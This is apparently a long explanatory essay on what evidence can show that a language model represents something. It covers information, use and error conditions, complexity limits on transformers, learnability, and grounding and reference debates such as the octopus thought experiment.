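# What Can Show What a Language Model Represents: Evidence from Design, Training, Behaviour, Probes and Interventions

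## What it means for a language model to represent something, and what could count as evidence

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to assign probabilities to what might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with some further training. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what a model acquires by learning to predict text. Some credit it with grammar, factual knowledge and even a model of the world. Others think it reproduces patterns of words and that readers supply the rest. Much of the disagreement is about representation, that is, whether a model has internal states that stand for things, such as the number of a noun or the position of a piece on a game board.

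Researchers can, for example, test a model on subject-verb agreement by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The subject is plural, but the noun next to the verb is singular, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would assign "is" the higher probability. Modern models do well on this and many similar tests, as Millière and Buckner report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026).

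A model that favours "are" may represent the subject as plural, meaning that some state between input and output stands for a plural subject and leads the model to favour "are". But the training text may also have contained this very phrase, or the model may match the verb to the first noun in the sentence, a rule that gives the right answer here and the wrong one after "Beside the cabinets the key". The word "are" is compatible with all three explanations. Choosing between them requires an account of what a representation is and some idea of which observations would reveal one.

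### The parts of a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design, each layer contains an attention mechanism, which updates a token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. Attention can thus add information about "keys" to the vector at "cabinet", three words later. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

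A language model's weights are the strengths of the connections in its network. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the finished model runs. Its activations are the numbers that its layers compute from a given input, so they differ from sentence to sentence. If a model represents the subject of a sentence as plural, that representation is a pattern of activations, and the weights hold at most a standing disposition to form such patterns.

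Training starts from random weights, and the first predictions are no better than chance. For each position in a training text the model computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it. An optimisation procedure compares this with the token that in fact came next and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This stage, pre-training on next-token prediction, yields a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good responses to prompts, and then use human rankings of responses to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Both stages change the weights, though by different standards of success.

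### Information, use and error

Machine learning researchers often use the word "representation" for any pattern of activations between input and output. On that usage, the question about the keys has a trivial answer. The philosopher William Ramsey objected in 2017 that if every causal intermediary between input and output counts as a representation, the representational theory of mind becomes "utterly vacuous". *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) takes this objection as a starting point. For example, a network with random weights also has states between input and output, and its outputs also depend on them. If those states are representations, then finding representations in a trained model is no evidence of what the training achieved.

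In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels at which researchers use the concept: representation as information, as usable information, and as information that the system actually uses. At the first level, any non-constant function of the data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues do not regard this loose usage as an error, since it lets computer scientists compare the mathematical properties of different encodings without settling a philosophical argument. But someone who says that a model produced "are" *because* it represented the subject as plural is explaining the model's behaviour, and the loose usage is too weak to support that explanation.

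In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define a representation, in the thicker sense, as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. They also distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. In the example, the vehicle would be a pattern of activations, and the content would be that the subject is plural. On Millière and Buckner's reading, naturalistic theories of what ties a vehicle to its content have converged on an information condition and a use condition, and they also need an account of error.

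The information condition requires the internal state to vary reliably with the feature it is said to represent. The usual measure of this is mutual information:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average uncertainty about its value, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows Y. Suppose X is the grammatical number of the subject in a set of test sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. Then H(X) is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let Y be a feature of the activations that is either high or low. If Y is high for every plural subject and low for every singular one, knowing Y removes all the uncertainty, so H(X|Y) = 0 and I(X,Y) = 1 bit. If Y is high for half of the singular subjects and half of the plural ones, knowing Y removes no uncertainty, so I(X,Y) = 0. If Y is high for 90% of plural subjects and low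 for 90% of singular ones, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so I(X,Y) is about 0.53 bits.

If we reverse the labels, so that Y is *low* for every plural subject and *high* for every singular one, the mutual information is still one bit. It measures only how closely two things vary together, not whether the state gets the feature right. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet its states carry as much information about the scene as those of someone without the glasses.

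Mutual information falls short in other ways too. Yetman notes that it is symmetric, so the subject's number carries exactly as much information about the activations as they carry about it, yet nobody thinks that the noun represents the network. Mutual information is also defined over a set of cases. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a single activation vector has no mutual information with anything, because a quantity that never varies cannot reduce uncertainty. To say that a model took *this* subject to be singular, one needs a way of decoding the activations that bears some relation to how the rest of the network uses them.

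The use condition requires the system's later processing to depend on the information that the state carries. A state can carry information that later stages don't use, or carry it in a form that they can't use. For example, signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before that information is easy to extract. If a language model represents grammatical number, the use condition implies that removing this information should disturb the model's choice of verb in an intelligible way. Harding discusses a model that continues "the man with the children" with a probability of 99% for "is" and 1% for "are". If removing number information brings the two to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using the information. If the probabilities instead move to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output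 may well be worse for the task, but the new verb still agrees with its subject, so the change is not evidence that the model represents number.

A state could meet both conditions and still be a mere link in a causal chain, without the capacity to be wrong. In the classic example, flies usually trigger a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is *fly or bee*, and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as something that any theory of representation has to face. The philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter notion of information does not help, because on his account a state carries the information that something is so only if it *is* so. As Goldstein and Levinstein observe in *Does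 ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a theory that equated representing with carrying this kind of information would rule out misrepresentation altogether.

The most common remedy appeals to function. On teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, a state's content depends on what a history of selection has made it *supposed* to respond to. If the frog's state persisted through evolution because it helped frogs catch flies, it is in error when a bee sets it off. Training a language model is also a form of selection. A pattern of activations that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural lowers the prediction error on many sentences, so the weights that produce it will tend to survive further updates. Tracking the subject's number then becomes the pattern's function, and the pattern misrepresents the subject if it takes its singular value on "The keys to the cabinet".

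A workable definition, then, is that a representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because of that information, and that can be wrong about it. The condition about error is hard to test, because whether a state is wrong depends on its function, which activations alone don't reveal. Millière and Buckner accept that tests of information and use cannot by themselves distinguish a genuine representation from a causal mediator; one also needs a theory of what the state is supposed to track. It is also not always clear which part of a model's history determines a state's function. Pre-training and post-training optimise different things, and Harding leaves open whether what a model picks up from its prompt should count as a further source of function. This matters little for grammatical number, since both stages of training presumably reward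 verbs that agree, but it may matter a great deal for states that are supposed to track facts about the world.

### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Harding and Yetman have each turned these philosophical ideas into something that an experimenter could check. Harding considers a system that performs a task. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs, on this proposal, if three criteria hold:

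- *Information*: the pattern bears information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on a particular input to misrepresent the property.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and declines to call them necessary and sufficient conditions, so that philosophers with different theories can adapt them. Yetman proposes four conditions and claims that they are jointly sufficient, while staying neutral on whether they are necessary. An internal state of a system represents a feature if:

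- *Information*: the state carries information about the feature.
- *Exploitability*: the system can exploit that information.
- *Behaviour*: exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, where robust means insensitive to small changes in the surrounding conditions.
- *Role*: the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman explains the conditions with a street map of Toronto. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk would not be exploiting its information about the streets. The role condition keeps nearly everything from representing nearly everything else. For example, the map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because its owner does not use it to do anything related to ink.

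The two lists overlap heavily. Yetman calls the information conditions nearly identical and treats behaviour and role as closely related to Harding's use criterion. One difference is that Harding ties representation to a task. Yetman thinks this loses too much generality, because a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. By this reasoning, a model that represents the keys as plural should show it in its pronouns as well as its verbs. An experiment on verbs alone supports a narrower claim, and Harding's formulation has the advantage of making that limit explicit.

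The more philosophical difference is that Yetman leaves misrepresentation out. Harding includes it because representations are supposed to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that the link between accuracy and success is too loose for this. A driver who systematically holds a perfect map the wrong way round will fail. A driver whose map is right only about the highways will do fine as long as she stays on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false.

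This objection counts against the first version of Harding's paper, from June 2023, in which Harding wrote that it is "precisely misrepresentation which explains" a model's failure on a given input. The fuller later version more carefully calls misrepresentation "one source of failure" and says that an incorrect representation typically, though not always, makes performance worse. The driver on the highways is no counterexample to that. The criterion itself was always weaker than the explanatory claim, since it asks only that error be possible. Yetman's own example also relies on the notion of error, since a map that depicts the side streets *incorrectly* fails to meet a standard of correctness. A state that amounts to knowledge could have been in place when the facts were different, and it would then have been a false belief.

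So Yetman has a good case for leaving misrepresentation off a checklist of sufficient conditions, and a weaker one for leaving it out of an account of what representations are. Researchers also need the notion to state some hypotheses about why a model makes an error. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation would be false if no state of the model carried information about parts of speech. If a state normally carries that information but has the value for *verb* here, then correcting the value should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

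### Six kinds of evidence

The next question is what would show that a model meets this definition. Millière and Buckner's 2024 introduction lists six "evidential targets", the aspects of a language model that people cite when they argue about its capacities. Their 2026 survey divides the evidence into properties of untrained models and properties of trained ones. The survey does not mention model size when making this division, but size belongs with the untrained properties because developers choose it before training.

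| Evidential target | What it amounts to for a large language model | Property of |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The transformer | Untrained model |
| Learning objective | Next-token prediction | Untrained model |
| Model size | About 10 billion to 1 trillion trainable parameters (2024 figures) | Untrained model |
| Training data | Text on the scale of the internet | Untrained model |
| Behaviour | Results on benchmarks and targeted experiments | Trained model |
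| Representations and computations | Results of probing and intervention experiments | Trained model |

A model's architecture and training objective are only indirect evidence of what it represents. Attention lets information about "keys" reach the position where the model predicts the verb, and next-token prediction rewards a network that brings it there. Both facts make it more likely that a trained model represents grammatical number, but they don't show that any particular model does.

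Behaviour (including a model's statements about its own workings) is more direct evidence than design or training, since it comes from the trained model itself. But behaviour is performance, or how well a system does on a task. Competence is the underlying capacity the task is meant to measure, the internal rules and states that explain what the system can do. A model may do well on a grammar test without the competence because it has memorised the test sentences, or do badly despite having it because something unrelated to grammar interferes.

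Evidence about internal processing bears most directly on the definition. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen feature from the activations, gives evidence about the information condition. An intervention, a deliberate change to the activations during processing, gives evidence about the use condition. The two can be combined when the model chooses the wrong verb form in a sentence. If a probe reads the wrong grammatical number from the activations, and an intervention that corrects the number also corrects the verb, Millière and Buckner count the result as defeasible evidence of misrepresentation, provided that a theory of content has already set the standard of correctness.

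Millière and Buckner conclude that many of the central disputes about language models "cannot be settled *a priori*" from the general features of an untrained model. They argue that much of the sceptical literature contains a redescription fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a system lacks a capacity merely because its operations can also be described in lower-level terms. Their conclusion leaves room for exceptions, some of which come from complexity theory. From the architecture and a few stated constraints, mathematicians can prove that a transformer cannot solve certain problems unless its designers modify it or change how it generates its answer.

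## The architecture: what can be proved before training

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token it produces, however long or difficult the preceding text. Some computations seem to need more consecutive steps than that, and if they do, training cannot add the missing steps. Results of this kind are the most secure that anyone has derived about language models without examining a trained one, but they are narrower than they may seem.

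### The bound on a single pass

Theorists usually pose a problem as a yes-or-no question about a string of symbols. PARITY, for instance, is the problem of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The strings can be any length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) defend this idealisation in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, arguing that a maximum length would make every problem finite and so erase many of the differences between problems.

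Proofs about what an architecture can compute usually compare it with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn one or more bits into a single bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if most of them are. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Sorting and multiplication are in TC⁰.

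Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve a problem exactly, at every input length, only if the problem is in TC⁰. The main assumptions are that:

- the number of layers stays the same as the input grows;
- on an input of n tokens, the network computes with numbers of roughly log n bits;
- the model answers straight after reading the input, without writing anything first.

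*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual strategy for proving such bounds, which is to build a small circuit for each operation in a layer, including the weighted averages that attention computes, and then join the circuits. Each layer adds a constant amount of depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

The assumed precision of log n bits lets a network keep track of positions in a text of n tokens, since ten bits are enough to number 1,000 positions and twenty are enough for a million. With a constant number of bits, a transformer could not spread its attention evenly over a very long text, because each token's share would round down to zero. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that constant precision confines a transformer to AC⁰, a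 smaller class without MAJORITY gates, in which even PARITY is unsolvable. David Chiang showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) that the TC⁰ bound still holds at far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

The bound concerns exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might still solve a hard problem easily when the input is short. The bound also rules out a problem only if that problem lies outside TC⁰, and nobody has proved this for most of the interesting candidates. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is even an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe it does not, so the limits are well supported, but nearly all of them depend on a conjecture.

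### A long chain of rearrangements

Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order A B C D E, and a text lists n swaps. The problem is to find the order of the books after the last swap. Swapping the books in positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E. Swapping positions 2 and 3 then gives B C A D E, and swapping positions 1 and 5 gives E C A D B. The same swaps in reverse order would give C E B D A, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough.

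Applying n rearrangements one after another takes n steps. A parallel machine can be faster, because it can combine every neighbouring pair into a single rearrangement at the same time, which halves the length of the list. Repeating this reduces eight rearrangements to one in three rounds, a thousand in ten and a million in twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, whereas the number of layers in a transformer is fixed.

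With fewer books there are shortcuts. With two, you only need to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd, which is PARITY again. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a general result by Liu and colleagues that constant-depth shortcuts exist whenever the group of rearrangements is solvable, an algebraic condition that holds for up to four objects and fails for five or more. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem with five objects is complete for NC¹, a class that allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in NC¹ therefore reduces to rearranging five objects, so if a fixed-depth transformer could track those rearrangements for lists of any length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

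If a single pass always produced an activation vector from which a simple readout could decode the final order of the books, adding that readout to the network would solve the problem at a fixed depth. So if the two classes differ, no transformer forms such a vector in one pass for lists of every length. A model may still represent the order after twenty swaps, or get it right most of the time on longer lists. And if one layer could carry out one round of combining, twenty layers would be enough for a million swaps, more than most texts contain.

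If the model can write before it answers, it can record the current order after each swap, so the next pass only has to read the latest order and apply one new swap. Li and colleagues explain that writing a token and reading it back resets the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Each pass remains shallow, but n passes in a row perform n serial steps. This works only if the written tokens contain the result, which explains why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

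Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Without intermediate steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the steps, the networks solved the task. To test whether the steps helped by giving the networks more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained another group with the same intermediate results as labels, but these networks could not read the results back while computing. They did not solve the task well either, which suggests that the improvement came from reading the steps back.

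How much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how many it writes. For an input of length n, around log n steps add little or nothing, because a chain that short has few possible contents. Ten binary tokens can take only 1,024 values, and a wide circuit can check them all at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that with a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and so can keep track of the books. If the number of steps may be any power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These constructions assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how layers normalise their inputs.

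A different architecture can also avoid the limit. Standard state-space models, which process text by updating a running summary, fall under the same bound, even though their design seems well suited to tracking a changing shelf. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal report in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that a small extension, in which the rule for updating the summary depends on the input, learns to compose permutations with a single layer. So the limit comes from fixed-depth parallel processing, and would apply to such a network whether or not it was trained to predict text.

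### Expressible, learnable and learned

These theorems are about whether a transformer can *express* a given function, meaning that some setting of its weights computes it. They don't show that the function is *learnable*, meaning that a certain kind of training on certain data will find such a setting, or that a given model has *learned* it. People often confuse these three claims when arguing about language models.

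If no setting of an architecture's weights computes a function, no trained model with that architecture will compute it. But training can also fail to find a setting that exists, so we can't infer that a model has learned a function because its architecture can express it, or that an architecture can't express a function because a model failed to learn it. PARITY is the standard example of a function that transformers can express but have trouble learning. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed transformers that recognise it, yet Strobl and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn it even for strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

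PARITY also shows how much an impossibility proof can depend on its conditions. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that transformers with ordinary attention cannot generate PARITY strings under two conditions. Roughly, small changes inside the network must have bounded effects, and its predictions must approach perfection as the strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak later gave two constructions for PARITY, which do not refute his proof because each violates one of these conditions.

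A model also may not have learned everything that models of its kind can learn. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* describes a test of ten language models on five documents, each narrating 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one. Someone who tested only one of the ten might have wrongly concluded that all language models can do this, or that none can. A single model's failure is therefore poor evidence of what its architecture can express.

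Knowing that a model computes a function does not tell us how it does so. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models trained or fine-tuned to compose permutations and found that they consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One closely resembles the method of combining neighbours in rounds. The other first determines whether the whole series amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps, which for five objects would cut the 120 possible orders to 60, and then combines in rounds to narrow down the rest. The mechanisms differ markedly in robustness, and the choice of intermediate training tasks can steer a model towards either. A proof about expressive power applies equally to both, so it cannot show which internal states a particular model uses.

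### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Long before transformers existed, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued from the general character of neural networks to a conclusion about all of them. Their paper of 1988, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, presents a dilemma that one can set out as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry, and this is no accident.
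2. What explains this is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes are sensitive to how the parts are arranged. A system that works this way has a classical, symbolic architecture.
3. A neural network either works this way or it does not.
4. If it does not, it fails to account for systematicity.
5. If it does, it merely implements a classical architecture and offers no alternative to one.

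Premise 1 is about people, premise 3 is a truism, and premise 5 depends largely on what we decide to call classical. Premise 4 is the one that evidence from trained networks could challenge, because researchers can test whether a network behaves systematically without first building symbols into it. Tests of compositional generalisation measure this directly by requiring a model to recombine familiar words in new ways. Millière and Buckner report that critics still dispute whether any network has passed. Part of the disagreement is about whether to compare networks with an idealised symbolic system, which never makes mistakes, or with people, who sometimes do.

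A network that passed would refute premise 4 only if it also lacked classical structure. Behaviour alone cannot show that, so one would have to look inside the network, for example at how it binds a variable to its value. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also reply that if training might just as easily have made the network unsystematic, the network's systematicity does not explain why human thought *has* to be systematic. That is a reasonable demand on a theory of the human mind. It matters less for deciding what a particular trained model represents, because a model that has acquired structured representations has them whether or not its architecture guaranteed them.

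Premise 5 does not support scepticism about language models, though sceptics sometimes like the dilemma. A network that "merely" implemented a symbolic system would represent Jerry, Paul and the relation between them. Such a network would disappoint someone who hoped that neural networks would replace the symbolic theory of mind, but it would be a strikingly positive result for the present question.

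### A proof that learning is intractable?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, ask whether any method can learn human-like behaviour from examples. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with a behaviour. She must find a program, no longer than a given length, that responds appropriately to situations slightly more often than chance. They argue that no method can find such a program in a feasible amount of time, given a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

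The proof reduces a decision problem to Dr Ingenia's learning task. We are given a source of examples and promised that either some program of the permitted length fits it perfectly or no such program beats chance. Deciding which is true is intractable if the conjecture holds. But if Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the source and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, she would know that a perfect one exists. Her method would therefore give a fast way to solve the decision problem, which contradicts the conjecture.

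Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. The reduction requires a method that works for any source the hard problem supplies, but Dr Ingenia only needs one that works for human behaviour, and a special case can be easy even when the general problem is hard. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof: defining "human-like" precisely, and accounting for the particular learning system's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others.

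I think this objection succeeds against the proof as it stands. The reduction uses no facts about people, so if we replaced the behaviours with labels on photographs of cats and dogs, the same steps would seem to show that nobody can train a network to tell the two apart. Language models also predict the next word of human text far better than chance, which is some reason to doubt that human text is among the hard cases, though it doesn't refute a theorem about arbitrarily large problems. Even a repaired proof would rule out only learning human-like behaviour as a whole, and a model could fall well short of that and still represent whether a noun is singular or plural.

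### What random transformers can already do

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested how much of a network's computation has to be learned in training. They left the internal layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, which convert tokens and positions into vectors at the input and the final vector into token probabilities at the output. Training could therefore change how information entered and left the network, but not how the layers in between processed it.

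These networks learned modular arithmetic, decimal addition, the balancing of parentheses and the recall of associated items, and could even generate text with some of the properties of natural language. Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic capabilities before training, and that a suitable encoding of the input is enough to elicit them. The embeddings still had to be learned, so the result does not show that an entirely untrained network can add. But it does mean that when a trained model computes something, part of the machinery may have been present before training. This is one reason experimenters compare trained networks with random ones.

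## The training objective: does predicting the next token rule anything out?

An architecture limits which functions a model could learn, and a training objective determines which of them training rewards. The objective for a base model is to predict the next token. Critics often treat this as enough to show that a language model cannot represent some feature X, where X might be the number of a noun, a rule of arithmetic or the city of Paris. The argument is usually brief, but one can spell it out as follows:

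1. Training optimised the model to predict the next token.
2. Therefore, all the model does is predict the next token.
3. A system that only predicts the next token cannot represent X.
4. Therefore, the model does not represent X.

### The missing premise

The phrase "all the model does" is ambiguous. It could refer to the model's outputs, which are always probabilities for the next token. Premise 2 is then true, but premise 3 needs an argument, because a model could arrive at a high probability for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by representing the subject as plural. The phrase could also mean that nothing happens inside the model except matching words to the words that usually follow them. Premise 3 is then more plausible, but premise 2 no longer follows from premise 1, because training scores only the predictions, and very different internal processes can lead to the same score.

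It is a redescription fallacy to argue that a language model can't represent X because it only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner compare this to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of neurons firing. Both descriptions are accurate, but the piano argument also needs a reason to believe that no arrangement of hammers and strings can produce harmony. Likewise, the argument about language models needs a reason to believe that no token predictor could represent X, however it works inside.

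Millière and Buckner trace the fallacy to two mistakes. One is forgetting post-training, which optimises a chatbot for more than prediction. The other is treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but animals also see, digest and remember where to find water, because these abilities helped their ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a model that learns to translate will make better predictions on texts that contain translations.

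None of this shows that a model represents X, and a critic may still be able to supply the missing premise. Complexity theory supplies it for certain computations, and the more ambitious arguments are meant to supply it for everything outside language.

### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more words, so the learner never reaches anything the words are about. Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He asked how such symbols could have *intrinsic* meaning, which doesn't depend on a human to interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models face the same difficulty, because a learner that has vectors instead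 of symbols is still confined to text.

In a 2020 thought experiment, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a conversation instead of a dictionary. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways may never notice the change. Even so, the word "coconut" in the octopus's messages seems to mean something only to the human who reads it.

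Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail to answer convincingly when a castaway asked about things it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks wrong, since Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answered such questions plausibly. But no amount of good behaviour could refute the claim about meaning, because that claim is compatible with the octopus answering flawlessly.

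Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them. A training corpus contains the expressions without the intentions, and they argue that nobody can reconstruct the intentions from the expressions alone. This is a reason why predicting text, however well, would not be enough to learn meaning, so the reasoning behind the story does not commit the redescription fallacy.

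The argument is not conclusive, because one side of a relation can carry a lot of information about the other. If the castaways write about rain mostly when it rains, their messages vary with the weather, and the octopus's internal states could come to vary with it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point about language models in a later blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*. People who live in the world write the text, so the text "bears the world's imprint". That would help a model meet the information condition, but the use condition and the possibility of error would have to be shown separately.

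The octopus might need more than eyes. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything its host perceives and does. Suppose engineers train a network on millions of recorded lifetimes to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "coconut" with the look and feel of coconuts, so it would have *sensorimotor* grounding, which links representations of words to sensory ones. But it would only have learned to continue recordings of other creatures' contact with the world, so it might lack *referential* grounding, which links a representation to the thing it is about.

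Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish links to other words, to a conversation partner's interpretation and to a stored body of knowledge. They conclude that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem, because all of these other links connect representations to more representations. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

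### Inherited reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply to the octopus argument by denying that speakers need their own contact with what they talk about. They draw on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that an initial act of naming fixes what a name refers to, and that speakers then pass this reference on to one another. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still refer to him, and so can someone whose beliefs about him are mostly false. As Millière and Buckner report the argument, a model's words could refer in this way too, if the model counts as part of the linguistic community whose texts it learned from.

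On Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name inherits its reference only if they intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several ways to avoid this problem. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers built the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that the intention is unnecessary because mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference. Lederman and Mahowald treat language models as cultural technologies whose outputs derive their meaning from human texts.

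Lederman and Mahowald also found a case that inheritance doesn't seem to cover. A model can make a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for part of the picture. Nobody has used the name before, so there is no reference to inherit. They suggest that we may credit a model with intentions if that gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour. This would solve the problem, but it would bring back the intentions that the theory of inheritance was meant to do without.

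Even a complete theory of inherited reference wouldn't settle what a model means by a sentence, if it means anything. Millière and Buckner imagine a model that ends a paragraph about a retiring chief executive with "She left the company in a strong position." This could mean that she was in a strong position or that the company was, and the reference of the individual words doesn't determine which. The theory also wouldn't settle whether any of the model's internal states represent things. A photocopier that copies a letter about Paris produces words that refer to Paris, although no state of the photocopier represents the city.

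### Statistical patterns and conceptual roles

The philosopher Lisa Titus makes a different argument from Bender and Koller's. As Millière and Buckner summarise her view, the best explanation of a language model's behaviour is that it is sensitive to statistical properties of words, not semantic ones. Because this claim compares two explanations, defending it requires showing that an explanation in terms of meaning adds nothing, and the existence of a statistical description doesn't show that. If a single hypothesis about meaning correctly predicted a model's responses to many differently worded questions, while the statistical account needed a separate correlation for each, that would count against Titus's view.

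Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the contrast. They adopt conceptual role semantics, the view that a word's meaning comes from its place in a network of related concepts and inferences. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although neither refers to a clear object. Text is good evidence about conceptual roles because its writers were using the concepts. In a language model, these roles would show up in the geometry of its vectors, such as the distances and angles between them. Millière and Buckner note that the geometry of much simpler word models already correlates with human ratings of how concepts are related.

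One objection is that a model could learn which words occur together without learning the inferences that connect them. "Thunder" often appears near "lightning", but a competent speaker also knows what follows from a report of thunder and what would count against it. Millière and Buckner think it is unclear whether next-token prediction gives a model these inferential roles or only an imitation of them. They add that the reply draws on the work of the philosopher Ned Block, who required a concept's role to connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and that a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. The theory also has trouble with change, because revising one part of the network of roles could alter every meaning in it.

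Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many different networks are internally coherent, and something has to determine which of them fits our world. A compass diagram keeps its internal pattern if we swap east and west throughout, so we cannot tell from the pattern alone which way is east. They accept that structure is informative. In one experiment they discuss, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical colour codes and asked for the codes of other colours, and it did well. This suggests that the model's colour vocabulary has roughly the structure of colour space. But the examples in the prompt may have anchored that structure to particular codes, so the experiment doesn't settle the question about meaning, which is what anchors the structure when nobody supplies examples.

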